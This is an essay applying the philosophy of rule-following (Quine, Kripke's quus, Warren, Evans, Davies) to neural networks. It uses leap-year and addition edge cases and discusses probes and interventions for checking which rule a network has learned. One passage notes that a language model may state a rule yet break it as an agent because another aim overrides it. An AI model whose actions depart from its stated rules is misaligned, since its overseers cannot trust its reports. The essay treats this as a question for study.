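# When a neural network knows a rule: criteria for systems that perform well but fail edge cases

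## What it can mean to know a rule

A rule fixes the correct output for every case in some domain, including cases nobody has encountered. A neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions, can match a rule on almost all of those cases and still fail on a few rare ones, called edge cases. Long before such networks were common, philosophers and linguists were arguing about what it takes to know a rule. Their arguments now bear on practical questions, such as whether a network has learned arithmetic or grammar, or whether a system that passes its safety tests will behave safely in untested situations.

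### A rule with a rare exception

The leap year rule is a small and complete example. According to the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, the Gregorian calendar counts a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 1600, 2000 and 2400 are leap years, but 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are not. Each 400-year cycle has 97 leap days.

A system that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year makes no errors for the years 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that span, 2000, is divisible by 400. Over any 400-year cycle it makes three errors, all in century years, so its accuracy is 99.25%. A tester who draws 100 years at random from the cycle has about a 47% chance (0.9925¹⁰⁰) of seeing no error.

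You can't tell from the score what a system has learned. A second system might be right about every century year but wrong about 2023, 2051 and 2178, for no apparent reason. It would also score 99.25% over the 400-year cycle, yet it seems to have the century exception that the first system lacks. If the test covers only 1901 to 2099, the first system gets a perfect score, as would a system with the full Gregorian rule.

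### Four readings of a failure

Suppose a system gives the answer that 1900 was a leap year. There are at least four ways to understand the mistake.

The system may follow a different rule exactly. The Julian calendar has a leap day every fourth year without exception, so 1900 is a leap year under it. A system that learned the Julian rule applies it correctly when it calls 1900 a leap year, but it fails the test if the tester had the Gregorian rule in mind.

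A system may also have the right rule with a clause missing. In *My First BillG Review* (Joel on Software, 2006), a former program manager on Microsoft's Excel team describes a human case. While comparing date functions, he noticed that Excel numbered 28 February 1900 as day 59 and 1 March as day 61. He concluded that 1900 must have been a leap year, since it is divisible by 4. A colleague told him he was wrong, and he looked it up and found the century exception. It is natural to say that he had known part of the Gregorian rule. But without its century exception, the Gregorian rule gives the same answer as the Julian rule for every year, so no list of answers can show whether someone has an incomplete Gregorian rule or the Julian rule. The two readings differ in what we would expect to find producing the answers and in what a repair would take. An engineer can add a missing clause and leave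 the rest alone, but may need to rebuild a system that uses a different rule.

A third possibility is that the system has the whole rule but slipped, meaning that something other than the rule caused the error. Someone who can recite the century exception may still answer "yes" to 1900 when tired or hurried, then correct the answer a moment later. Excel's error is somewhat like a slip because it is confined to one year, but it is permanent and deliberate. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the program is wrong about 1900 and right about all other century years, including 2100. A tester who checked only 1900 would conclude that Excel follows the Julian rule, but checking 2100 would refute that. The programmers included the error to keep Excel's day numbers the same as those of an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3.

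Last, the answers may come from a patchwork of heuristics rather than a single rule. A heuristic is a shortcut that gives the rule's answer in common cases but can give a wrong one elsewhere. A system might combine a memorised list of recent leap years, a check of the last digit, and an association between leap years and American presidential elections, which also fell in 1800 and 1900. Such a system could do very well on ordinary years, but its answers on century years would depend on which shortcut dominated. It might get 1900 right from the list and 1800 wrong from the elections.

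Lotus 1-2-3 shows how programmers can have good reasons for taking a shortcut. The Excel manager's colleague guessed that the Lotus programmers, who had to fit everything into 640K of memory, tested only whether the last two binary digits of the year were zero. That test is fast and always detects divisibility by 4. It counts as a heuristic only because it stood in for the Gregorian rule, and if the colleague guessed right, the programmers accepted errors in two months of 1900.

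| System | 1900 | 2000 | 2100 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregorian rule | common | leap | common | none |
| Divisible by 4 | leap | leap | leap | 3 in every 400 years |
| Gregorian rule without the 400-year clause | common | common | common | 1 in every 400 years |
| Excel | leap | leap | common | 1900 only |

Well-chosen questions can help tell systems apart. In the table, the year 2100 separates Excel from a system that only checks whether a year is divisible by 4. Telling apart systems that give the same answer to every question requires some account of how they produce those answers.

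### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The weakest relation a system can have to a rule is conformity, which requires only that its outputs match the rule, whatever produces them. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a cyclist rounding a corner conforms to a complicated set of physical equations, but she need not know any of them to keep her balance. The same behaviour also conforms to many rules at once. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour matches the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it equally matches the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules, but the network's answer would only be more behaviour and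 would not explain what in the network produced it.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule when the rule truly describes it. Behaviour is guided by a rule when the rule is among its causes, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. He imagined two different English grammars that pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences as correct. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both also fit the behaviour of native English speakers but don't guide it, because native speakers did not learn English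 from rules.

Quine criticised a position between the two. The linguist Chomsky had written in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that every speaker has mastered and internalised a grammar, though the speaker may be unaware of its rules and perhaps unable to become aware of them. If so, two grammars could allow the same sentences and only one of them be the grammar in the speaker's head. Quine asked what evidence would show which one it was. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. He argued that asking native speakers which division is the real one would not help, because the linguists themselves do not understand the question until they have a test for it. Quine did not rule out an unspoken system of rules, but he wanted explicit criteria before he would believe in one. He thought the evidence might come from which transformations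 or inferences speakers accept, in addition to which sentences they accept. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these objections, but argues that he did not.

The middle position is usually called tacit knowledge. The system has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes, but it contains no statement of the rule. The strongest relation is explicit knowledge, in which the system has a stored statement of the rule, or can produce one, and consults it when it acts. Budding's example is an expert system such as Cyc, which looks up statements in a database while working out an answer.

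Quine's notion of guidance combines stating a rule with acting because of it. A system might do the first without the second, for example by reciting the leap-year rule flawlessly but using an unrelated shortcut to answer questions about particular years. Explicit knowledge of a rule therefore requires a system both to state the rule and to use it.

Quine's demand for evidence is easier to meet for neural networks than it was for people, because researchers can examine and change a network's internal parts, which they cannot do with a native speaker. Budding relies on this in her reply to Quine. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge, which depend on whether one internal mechanism is the common cause of all the outputs that fall under the rule.

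### Competence and performance

Whether a failure counts as a slip depends on a distinction Chomsky drew in the same book between competence, the speaker-hearer's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, one free of memory limits, distractions, shifts of attention and errors in applying the knowledge. Real speech is full of false starts and broken rules, so the linguist has to infer the underlying system of rules from it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on AI agents, applies the distinction to language models. A single test can't establish that a model has or lacks a capacity, and a model may fail because of the wording of the question or the format of the answer. The distinction can also be abused. If every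 error can be attributed to performance, no error counts against the claim that the system has the rule, so a defender who calls a failure a slip needs independent evidence of what interfered.

### How a network comes to follow anything

A neural network is a long calculation that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. To make one that classifies years, engineers would turn each year into numbers, run these through the calculation and read the result as "leap" or "common". The weights start out random, so the first answers are random too. A training program then compares each answer with the correct one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until most of the answers are right. Most language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word of a text.

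No one writes the rule into the weights. The training program works only from the examples and the size of the error. If every example falls between 1901 and 2099, a network that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 and a network with the full Gregorian leap-year rule both have zero error, so the examples don't favor either one. The years 1900 and 2100 are then out-of-distribution, meaning that they fall outside the range of the training data.

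More testing does not help if the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Budding describes an image classifier, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that labelled pictures of horses correctly by responding to a watermark that every horse picture in the training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test did not expose the problem.

Training produces a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does or outputs. A leap-year network maps a year to a verdict, and a game-playing network maps a position to a move. A policy describes behaviour but not mechanism, and quite different mechanisms can give the same policy, as they can in ordinary software. According to the manager's story in Joel on Software, Excel and Microsoft's Visual Basic assign the same number to every date from 1 March 1900 onward, but Excel counts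 a day that never existed, while Visual Basic starts its count one day earlier.

### Looking inside

Researchers have two main tools for looking beyond the policy. The first is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. For the leap-year network, they might record the activity for thousands of years and train a probe to tell whether 100 divides the year. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activity. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful probe may have learned to work out the property for itself, and that the network may not use the information that the probe reads. Both concerns are serious here because the network receives the year's digits as input, so traces of a final "00" will probably be somewhere in its activity whether or not it treats century years differently.

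Researchers can address the second worry with an intervention, in which they change the network's internal activity or weights and observe the effect on its output. They might take the activity for 2024, an ordinary leap year, and shift it to the pattern that marks a century year not divisible by 400. If the network uses that pattern as the Gregorian rule requires, its answer should change from "leap" to "common". If the answer stays the same, the probe had probably found a pattern the network doesn't use.

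Researchers can also use interventions to distinguish a shared mechanism from memorisation. Suppose a network answers correctly for 2100, 2200 and 2300. Disabling one component might make all three answers wrong while ordinary years stay right, as we would expect if a single mechanism handled the century exception. If only 2100 goes wrong, the network more likely stored the three years separately. Before the intervention, the two networks could have given the same answers to every question.

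Van Duijn and colleagues rate evidence from interventions as the strongest and scarcest kind they discuss. It requires access to a model's weights, which restricts most of the research to small models and narrow tasks. For many claims about the largest systems, outsiders still rely mostly on behaviour.

### Knowing, winning and obeying

Skill is easy to confuse with knowledge of a rule. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and what counts as checkmate, but not which legal moves are good, so a beginner can know all of them and lose every game. A person can also play decent chess for years without learning that a player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence that a system knows any particular rule, especially one that seldom decides a game.

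The other is the disposition to obey the rule. Drivers who speed usually know the limit. Similarly, Microsoft knows that Excel is wrong about 1900, and explains in a support article why it hasn't fixed the error. A correction would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day, whereas the error affects only the days of the week before March 1900, which few people look up. Teaching Microsoft the Gregorian rule would therefore change nothing, though an observer who saw only the program might attribute the error to ignorance.

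Language models show the same gap between knowing and doing. Van Duijn and colleagues note that what a model states in text is sometimes inconsistent with what it does as an agent. A model that can recite a rule but breaks it may lack any internal structure connecting the statement to its actions. Alternatively, it may have that structure, but some other aim or pressure overrides it. More instruction in the rule might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

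## Kripke's plus and quus: what past behaviour cannot settle

The Julian and Gregorian leap-year rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099 but disagree on 2100. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, that whenever someone learns a rule from examples, those examples also fit other rules that give different answers in new cases. In section 185, a teacher has trained a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, thinking he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't refute him by pointing to the numbers below 1000, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

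Even a very short series has many continuations. Doubling continues 2, 4, 8 with 16, while adding 2 and 4 by turns continues it with 10. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a formula that produces 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and then 7004:

f(n) = 1165n³ − 6989n² + 12814n − 6988

Wittgenstein argues in sections 198 to 201 that interpreting the instruction cannot settle how the pupil should apply it, because an interpretation only adds more words, which people can also apply in different ways. If following a rule always required an interpretation, every action would agree with the rule under some interpretation, so the rule would exclude nothing. As Ghojogh and Ghojogh read the remarks up to section 242, Wittgenstein still considered rules useful. People learn to apply a rule through examples, training and correction, in a practice whose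 members accept some applications and reject others.

### The sum 68 + 57

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a step-by-step argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented it as the problem that struck him when he read Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he did not endorse it.

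Suppose a woman has never added any number as large as 57. For anyone there is some such limit, since nobody has done more than finitely many sums. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition. According to the sceptic, if she wants to go on using "plus" as before, she should answer 5. Kripke agreed that the suggestion is wild, but it is not logically impossible, so there ought to be some fact about her that makes it false. The sceptic considers the candidate facts and finds that none does. If no fact made it true that she meant addition in the past, the same reasoning applies to what she means now and to every other word. The argument concludes that nobody means anything,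 which Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

One candidate is the instructions she learned at school: add the units, write down the last digit, carry the rest, move one column to the left. The sceptic replies that by "carry" she may have meant "carry if both numbers are below 57". Defining "carry" takes more words, which the sceptic can reinterpret too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists other candidates Kripke considered, including a mental image, a special feeling of meaning plus, and the idea that she is a machine whose operations embody addition. The machine is closest to a neural network. A real machine has limited memory and parts that wear out, so somebody has to say which of its outputs come from the design and which from a fault.

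### Why this is not a problem about prediction

Ordinary doubt about induction concerns what will happen next, such as whether a system that has done 10,000 sums correctly will do the next one correctly. Better evidence reduces that doubt, but Kripke's sceptic already allows the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour. Even if we could predict with certainty that she will say 125, we would not know whether 125 was the right answer or a slip by someone who meant quus.

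Most commentators therefore think the question is what makes an answer correct, though Hannah Ginsborg thinks it is what the woman can know. A fact that settled the question would have to determine the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Kripke also required it to show why she *should* give that answer, and philosophers still dispute how strong this "should" is.

For a trained network, what it will answer and what it should answer are entirely separate questions. An engineer who has the weights can calculate the network's answer to any sum it accepts as input. But the calculation produces right and wrong answers in the same way, and nothing in it marks an output as an error.

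*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) uses Kripke's argument to claim that a language model based only on a finite record of past use can't capture what words mean, because infinitely many quus-like functions fit that record. The argument alone can't show that people have something models lack, because Kripke's sceptic raises the same objection about a person, even when all the facts about her mind are known. The argument has also inspired experiments on networks that add.

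### What she would have answered

The most popular reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if dropped. Likewise, the woman may have been disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. On the simplest version of this view, she means addition by "plus" if, for any two numbers, she would answer with their sum. Engineers may find this view natural, since a network's policy is in effect the full set of its dispositions, including those that no test has triggered.

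The first difficulty is that her dispositions don't cover every number. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, so her dispositions fit both. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is also disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, a survey of the debate, was fairly sympathetic to this reply. Physicists state laws for ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if ideal gases existed. But he added that some idealisations are illegitimate. A tortoise can't outrun a hare just because a much bigger and faster tortoise would. By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had turned against the reply. With a brain the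 size of the universe, the woman would add the huge numbers correctly, but she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody credits her with the potential to be world champion.

A worse difficulty is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8, drops the 1, and adds 1 and 1 to get 28. Her answers match a function that adds each column and keeps only the last digit. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means that function and has never made a mistake. We want to say that 28 is wrong, but that assumes she means addition, and her dispositions were supposed to determine whether she does.

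Boghossian gives an example outside arithmetic. On a dark night he would call some cows "horse". If the word means whatever he would apply it to, it means "horse or cow", and he would be right about those cows. A theory that equates correct use with what a speaker would do therefore cannot count any use as a mistake.

Suppose a network adds numbers of five or more digits correctly, except that it fails to carry out of the fourth column when the first number ends in 9999. It answers 39,999 + 20,005 with 50,004, when the sum is 60,004. On random numbers it errs about once in 10,000 sums. Its outputs match another function, here called the 9999 function, which subtracts 10,000 from the sum in exactly those cases. The network scores 99.99% at addition and 100% at the 9999 function, so the simple dispositional theory implies that it computes the 9999 function flawlessly.

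A second network also gets one sum in 10,000 wrong, but the cause is hardware that occasionally corrupts a digit. The errors can occur on any sum, and the network usually gets the same sum right on a second attempt. A good reply to Kripke should address both networks.

### Ideal conditions

People add badly when drunk or exhausted, so a defender of the dispositional theory might count only what people would do under ideal conditions. According to Boghossian, this requires finding a property that belongs to all and only the dispositions to use a term correctly, and describing it without mentioning meaning or correctness.

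The noisy network poses no great problem, because we can describe intact hardware without mentioning addition, and on intact hardware the errors disappear. The 9999 network makes its errors on intact hardware, and fatigue does not cause them. Stipulating that conditions are ideal only when it carries properly would assume that it is supposed to add.

Boghossian discusses a proposal by Fred Dretske that seems to suit machine learning well. Dretske held that the conditions that count are those in which the speaker first learned the term. For a network, that suggests the training data. If the training data contained no first numbers ending in 9999, addition and the 9999 function agree throughout the training range, and the proposal gives no basis for choosing between them. If the data did contain such numbers, with the correct sums, the network errs in the conditions that were supposed to rule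 out error.

Boghossian also has a general argument against ideal conditions. What someone believes on seeing a bird depends on her other beliefs. She may take a currawong for a magpie because she thinks that is what magpies look like, or because she has heard that only magpies live nearby. The theorist would have to exclude an unlimited number of background beliefs to rule out every such mistake. The theorist could also identify those beliefs only by their content, which is what the theory was meant to explain. This problem matters less for a network that only adds than for a language model, whose answer about a bird can depend on anything else in the prompt.

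Suppose, though, that somebody found conditions in which people always gave the sum. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks why those conditions should matter more than others. A person may have both a disposition to say 125 when sober and a disposition to say 5 under LSD. The theorist has to explain what gives the sober disposition authority over the other, and yielding the answers we like isn't enough.

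### Simplicity

David Lewis defended the naive answer to Kripke in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He wrote that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Since nothing in the person amounts to an intention to treat big numbers differently, he concluded, she intends addition. Lewis supported this with a theory in which some properties are objectively more natural than others. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction" because its definition needs an "or".

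Boghossian later objected that he could see no notion of naturalness that covered both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw has defended a version that uses only everyday ideas of regularity and uniformity. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that a speaker knows at once that 125 fits what she meant, without working out which hypothesis about her past is simplest. That objection carries little weight for networks, because engineers are willing to infer what a network computes.

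For the 9999 network, addition is the simpler candidate, since the 9999 function needs an extra clause. But on the usual reading, Lewis picks the most natural candidate *among those that fit the facts about use*. If those facts include the answer 50,004, addition does not fit. To choose it anyway, we would have to let simplicity outweigh the misfit, and Lewis's theory does not specify how to weigh one against the other. One error in 10,000 seems forgivable, but Smith's dropped carries are also simple and regular.

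Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. If we had only a system's answers for 1901 to 2099 and chose the simplest rule that fit, we would attribute the Julian rule to it even if its weights contained a working century exception. Lewis's remark that nothing in the person marks out the big numbers is more useful than his preference for simple functions, because we can check whether anything in a network marks out particular inputs. Either something inside the 9999 network responds to a final 9999, or its carrying process breaks down there without any special detector. These are different faults, although the network computes the same function in both cases.

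### Warren's single steps

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) contains the dispositional theory that recent critics discuss most. It starts from the fact that people do long sums in short steps. Guardo gives the example of a very slow adder who tries to compute 714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825 but will die before the fourteenth step, which is to add 1 and 3. He is still able to add 1 and 3. On Warren's theory, the adder has a *composite* disposition to give the sum, because he is disposed to do each step and the steps link up to produce the answer.

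Breaking addition into column steps is a better response to the problem of very large numbers than imagining a bigger brain. Each step takes two digits and a possible carry, so a learner needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different steps, all of which a tester could check, plus the habit of moving left and repeating.

To deal with errors, Warren adds three conditions. The situation must be *normal*, with nothing interfering with the adder's thinking. The disposition must be *general*, appearing in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. It must also be *stable*, meaning that the share of other answers tends to zero as the number of attempts grows. A person who once forgets to carry in the seventeenth step has made a mistake in adding, because in normal situations he has a general and stable disposition to carry there.

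The noisy network passes easily if we count corrupted digits as interference. The 9999 network is harder to judge. Repeating the sum doesn't help, because the network answers 50,004 every time, so its disposition to drop the carry is stable. Whether a disposition is general depends on how we group the cases. If we take all sums in which the first number has a 9 in the fourth column and a carry is due, the network carries about 999 times in 1,000, so dropping the carry is an error. If we take only the fourth step of 39,999 + 20,005, it never carries. Warren's example concerns a step *of this problem*, which suggests the narrower grouping. On that grouping, the network is computing the 9999 function and 50,004 is correct.

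Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, objects that Warren has not said what makes a set of situations a class. Berg also gives the counterexample of a person who quadds on every prime-numbered attempt and adds on all the others. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the share of attempts that deviate from addition tends to zero, and Warren's conditions can't distinguish this person from an adder.

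Inspecting the network's mechanism helps with both objections. A network that starts every sum from the same weights and keeps no record of earlier sums cannot count its attempts, so it could not change its behaviour on the prime-numbered ones. Researchers can also group sums by the mechanism that computes them. If one component handles the carry from the fourth column in all sums, those sums form a class because they share a cause, as in Davies's criterion. If different components handle different digit patterns, the sums belong to one class only because the tester grouped them that way.

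Berg's last objection survives this. Warren admits that his conditions may let some errors through. Berg replies that the task was to explain what makes them errors rather than to filter them out, and that if dispositions determine meaning, no disposition that passes the conditions can count as mistaken. I find this persuasive against Warren's theory of meaning, but it does little to undermine single steps as a description of how a system gets its answers.

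### Agreement with other people

Kripke's solution, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact about the individual and describe when other people are entitled to say that someone means addition. That person's answers must agree with theirs often enough, especially in easy cases, and any wrong answers must not be bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. An answer of 50,004 looks like a missed carry, so a teacher would say that the 9999 network was adding and had made a mistake. The teacher would say the same of the noisy network unless its corrupted digits produced a very odd answer.

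Boghossian doubts that agreement is the real basis for crediting someone with a rule. If he knew that he was drunk, he would require Jones to give the sum, not to agree with him, before crediting Jones with addition. He also objects to a stronger view, once held by Wright, that correctness consists in agreement. A cow that fools one person on a dark night could fool 17,000, and on this view they would all be right to call it a horse. Networks that learned from the same flawed data can likewise share a fault, so agreement among ten of them may be weak evidence that any of them is right.

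Boghossian concludes that facts about meaning are real but can't be reduced to facts of another kind. Kripke dismissed this option as desperate, and Boghossian replies that Kripke never showed it to be false. Boghossian also argues that the sceptical conclusion undermines itself, because if every statement about what a sentence means is false, no sentence means anything, including the sceptic's. These arguments may answer the sceptic, but they don't identify anything an engineer could look for in a network.

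Ginsborg's 2011 account lies between these positions. On this account, someone means addition if she is disposed to give certain answers and also takes each answer to be *appropriate* to what came before. Ginsborg calls this normativity primitive because the person doesn't need to grasp a rule first. Critics reply that a pattern of answers can fit several functions even if each answer seems appropriate. The account can't be applied to the 9999 network until someone explains what it would mean for a network to take 50,004 as appropriate. A high confidence score isn't enough, since the network could be equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

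### Matching a rule without following it

Some philosophers use Wittgenstein's appeal to practice to argue that a machine can give the correct sum every time and still not follow the rule for addition. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that a rule-follower must belong to a practice where others can challenge, correct and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences. People assess what a language model produces, but the model undertakes no commitments. Fenoglio concludes that no behaviour could satisfy the criterion, because it concerns a system's position among others. This view leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

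The best reply is that some artificial agents hold one another to a standard. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that develop signals from scratch while working on a shared task. Each signal encodes the sender's state, and the receiver's success in acting on it is a public check on the signal. The paper argues that this meets Wittgenstein's conditions for a language game, and that whether the agents follow a rule or merely accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments. Fenoglio rejects a similar claim about conventions that arise among language models, arguing that these become norms only when people treat them as norms.

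Fenoglio's position rests on the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as correct. This is the sceptic's conclusion, which is contested, and Boghossian's survey gives reasons to resist it. Children also present a difficulty, because they are corrected long before they can correct anyone else. If a child later becomes a rule-follower by checking her own sums and objecting to other people's, a machine could do the same, and its behaviour would then count as evidence of rule-following. Fenoglio may still be right that people remain responsible for a machine's errors. But the criterion is too coarse to help with edge cases, because a flawless calculator and the 9999 network both fail it.

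### What is left for inspection

The people who train a network to add set the standard for its answers. They wanted sums, so 50,004 is wrong. Community agreement and the practice of correction explain how there can be such a standard, and Ginsborg's primitive normativity is another attempt to explain it. None of these accounts explains how the network arrived at 50,004.

The more useful replies for that purpose are Warren's, once we group steps by their causes, and Lewis's remark about treating some cases differently. Following them, we would look for a carrying mechanism that works across many sums, and then for whatever stops it after 9999. If a separate component blocks a general mechanism, there is a good case for saying that the network has the rule but slips. If the mechanism never covered those cases, the network has an incomplete rule or a different one. If there is no general mechanism,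 only many responses to particular digit patterns, "heuristics" is the better description. Considering ideal conditions is less useful, but it helps separate hardware faults from faults in what the network learned.

A determined sceptic can reinterpret a description of the mechanism too. But if quus correctly predicts what the network will do with untested sums, something in the network must make it behave differently when a number is 57 or more, and researchers can look for that.

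## Evans's language of a hundred sentences: one mechanism or many

To find a carrying mechanism inside a network, we need a way to tell one mechanism from many. The British philosopher Gareth Evans worked on this problem in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language of a hundred sentences. Each sentence is one of ten predicates, *F* to *O*, followed by one of ten names, *a* to *j*. For example, *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

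One theory of what a speaker of this language understands is a list of a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another has twenty-one. Ten axioms give the person each name stands for, ten give the condition each predicate expresses, and the last makes a sentence true when the person named meets the condition. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we can't tell which one a speaker has by asking her what the sentences mean. Quine raised the same problem with two grammars of English, but in this language we can check every sentence.

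### Learning, forgetting and correcting

Evans treated each theory as a claim about causes inside the speaker. According to Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Evans used "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense, so that having a disposition means having an underlying state that causes the behaviour. A speaker with the list has a hundred such states, one for each sentence, while a speaker with the words has twenty, one for each word. Two of these twenty states help explain her reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps explain her reactions to ten sentences.

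The two speakers would learn differently from ten sentences chosen to contain all twenty words. The one who learns individual words could then understand the other ninety sentences without having heard them, provided she can tell which part of each meaning comes from the name, while the one who learns whole sentences would understand only those ten.

They would also forget differently. Suppose a speaker loses ten sentences after an injury, and all ten contain *a*. She has probably lost the word. If she had lost ten at random from a list, the chance that all ten shared a word would be less than one in 800 billion.

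Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant, but he doubted that they favoured the theory with axioms for words, because someone could keep the list and add that a single neural state contributes to every sentence containing *a*. This objection is serious if the aim is to explain meaning. It matters less for a neural network, because an engineer would find a list of the network's answers and an account of their shared causes very useful.

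Wright also pointed out that Evans counted twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. Evans had defined the state for each word by how the speaker responds to sentences that combine it with another word she knows. These twenty states account for her understanding of all hundred sentences, so the axiom about combining words adds nothing to the explanation. The speaker might equally have a theory of twenty axioms, with the rule of combination built into the axiom for each predicate.

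Martin Davies discussed this difference of one axiom in twenty in a 1987 paper subtitled *Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?* According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he argued that we can distinguish the two theories by how a speaker revises her understanding. Suppose the word order comes to indicate the past tense, so that *Fa* now means that John was bald. A speaker with a separate rule of combination can reinterpret all hundred sentences by making one change, but a speaker whose rule is built into the predicates has to make ten.

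Davies also used revision to deal with a flaw in the evidence from forgetting. He imagined a speaker who stores a hundred sentence meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient keep the cells alive, one supplying the rows and the other the columns. If the supply to the row for *a* fails, she loses every sentence containing *a*, as if she had forgotten the word, although she never had a separate entry for it. But if she corrects the meaning of *Fa*, the other nine sentences containing *a* don't change.

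| What the speaker has | Stored items | Typical loss | Effect of one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of sentences | 100 | one sentence | one sentence |
| Words and a rule of combination | 21 | ten sentences, or all if the rule goes | ten sentences, or all if the rule changes |
| Words, with the rule built into the predicates | 20 | ten sentences | ten sentences |
| A list in the nutrient grid | 100 | ten sentences | one sentence |

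The grid shows how disabling part of a network can mislead researchers. If switching off one component makes a leap-year network wrong about 2100, 2200 and 2300 together, the component may only have been keeping three separately memorised answers working, as the nutrient does. To rule this out, researchers would need to change what the component holds and check whether all three answers change to match. The blog post suggests that someone might invent a similar story for revision, since Davies had not explained what makes a causal process informational. That may be right, but the story would need a mechanism that alters ten entries correctly whenever one of them changes, and such a mechanism would begin to resemble a representation of the word.

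### Davies's three conditions

In *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies turned this approach into three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding explains them with a small imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. The network's inputs are about the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate, and its outputs name cities, so it meets this condition easily.

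*Causal systematicity* is the main condition. When several transitions from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a single component must take part in all of them. In Davies's words, it "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". For example, one component might produce "Paris" for every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. A network that had memorised each sentence would give the same answers through a separate process for each.

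*Syntactic structure* concerns how an input reaches the right component. Davies used "syntactic" to mean a physical property of the input that determines what it causes, not a grammatical one. All inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share such a property, for example the activity of a particular unit.

Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail this last condition. In these networks, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" may produce a somewhat different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the patterns, he argued, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component, so the network isn't causally systematic and has no tacit knowledge.

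Evans's argument depends on how exact the match must be. A coin slot accepts worn and new coins, although no two have quite the same shape, and the same mechanism releases the ticket each time. A component in a network could likewise respond to a range of patterns. There may therefore be a common cause even without an identical shared property, although we then lose an easy guarantee of one.

### Budding's weaker condition

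Budding keeps the first two conditions and relaxes the third. Current language models are transformers, a type of network that begins by turning each word into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Words with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Budding argues that this is enough, because inputs with similar meanings then tend to follow similar paths through the network.

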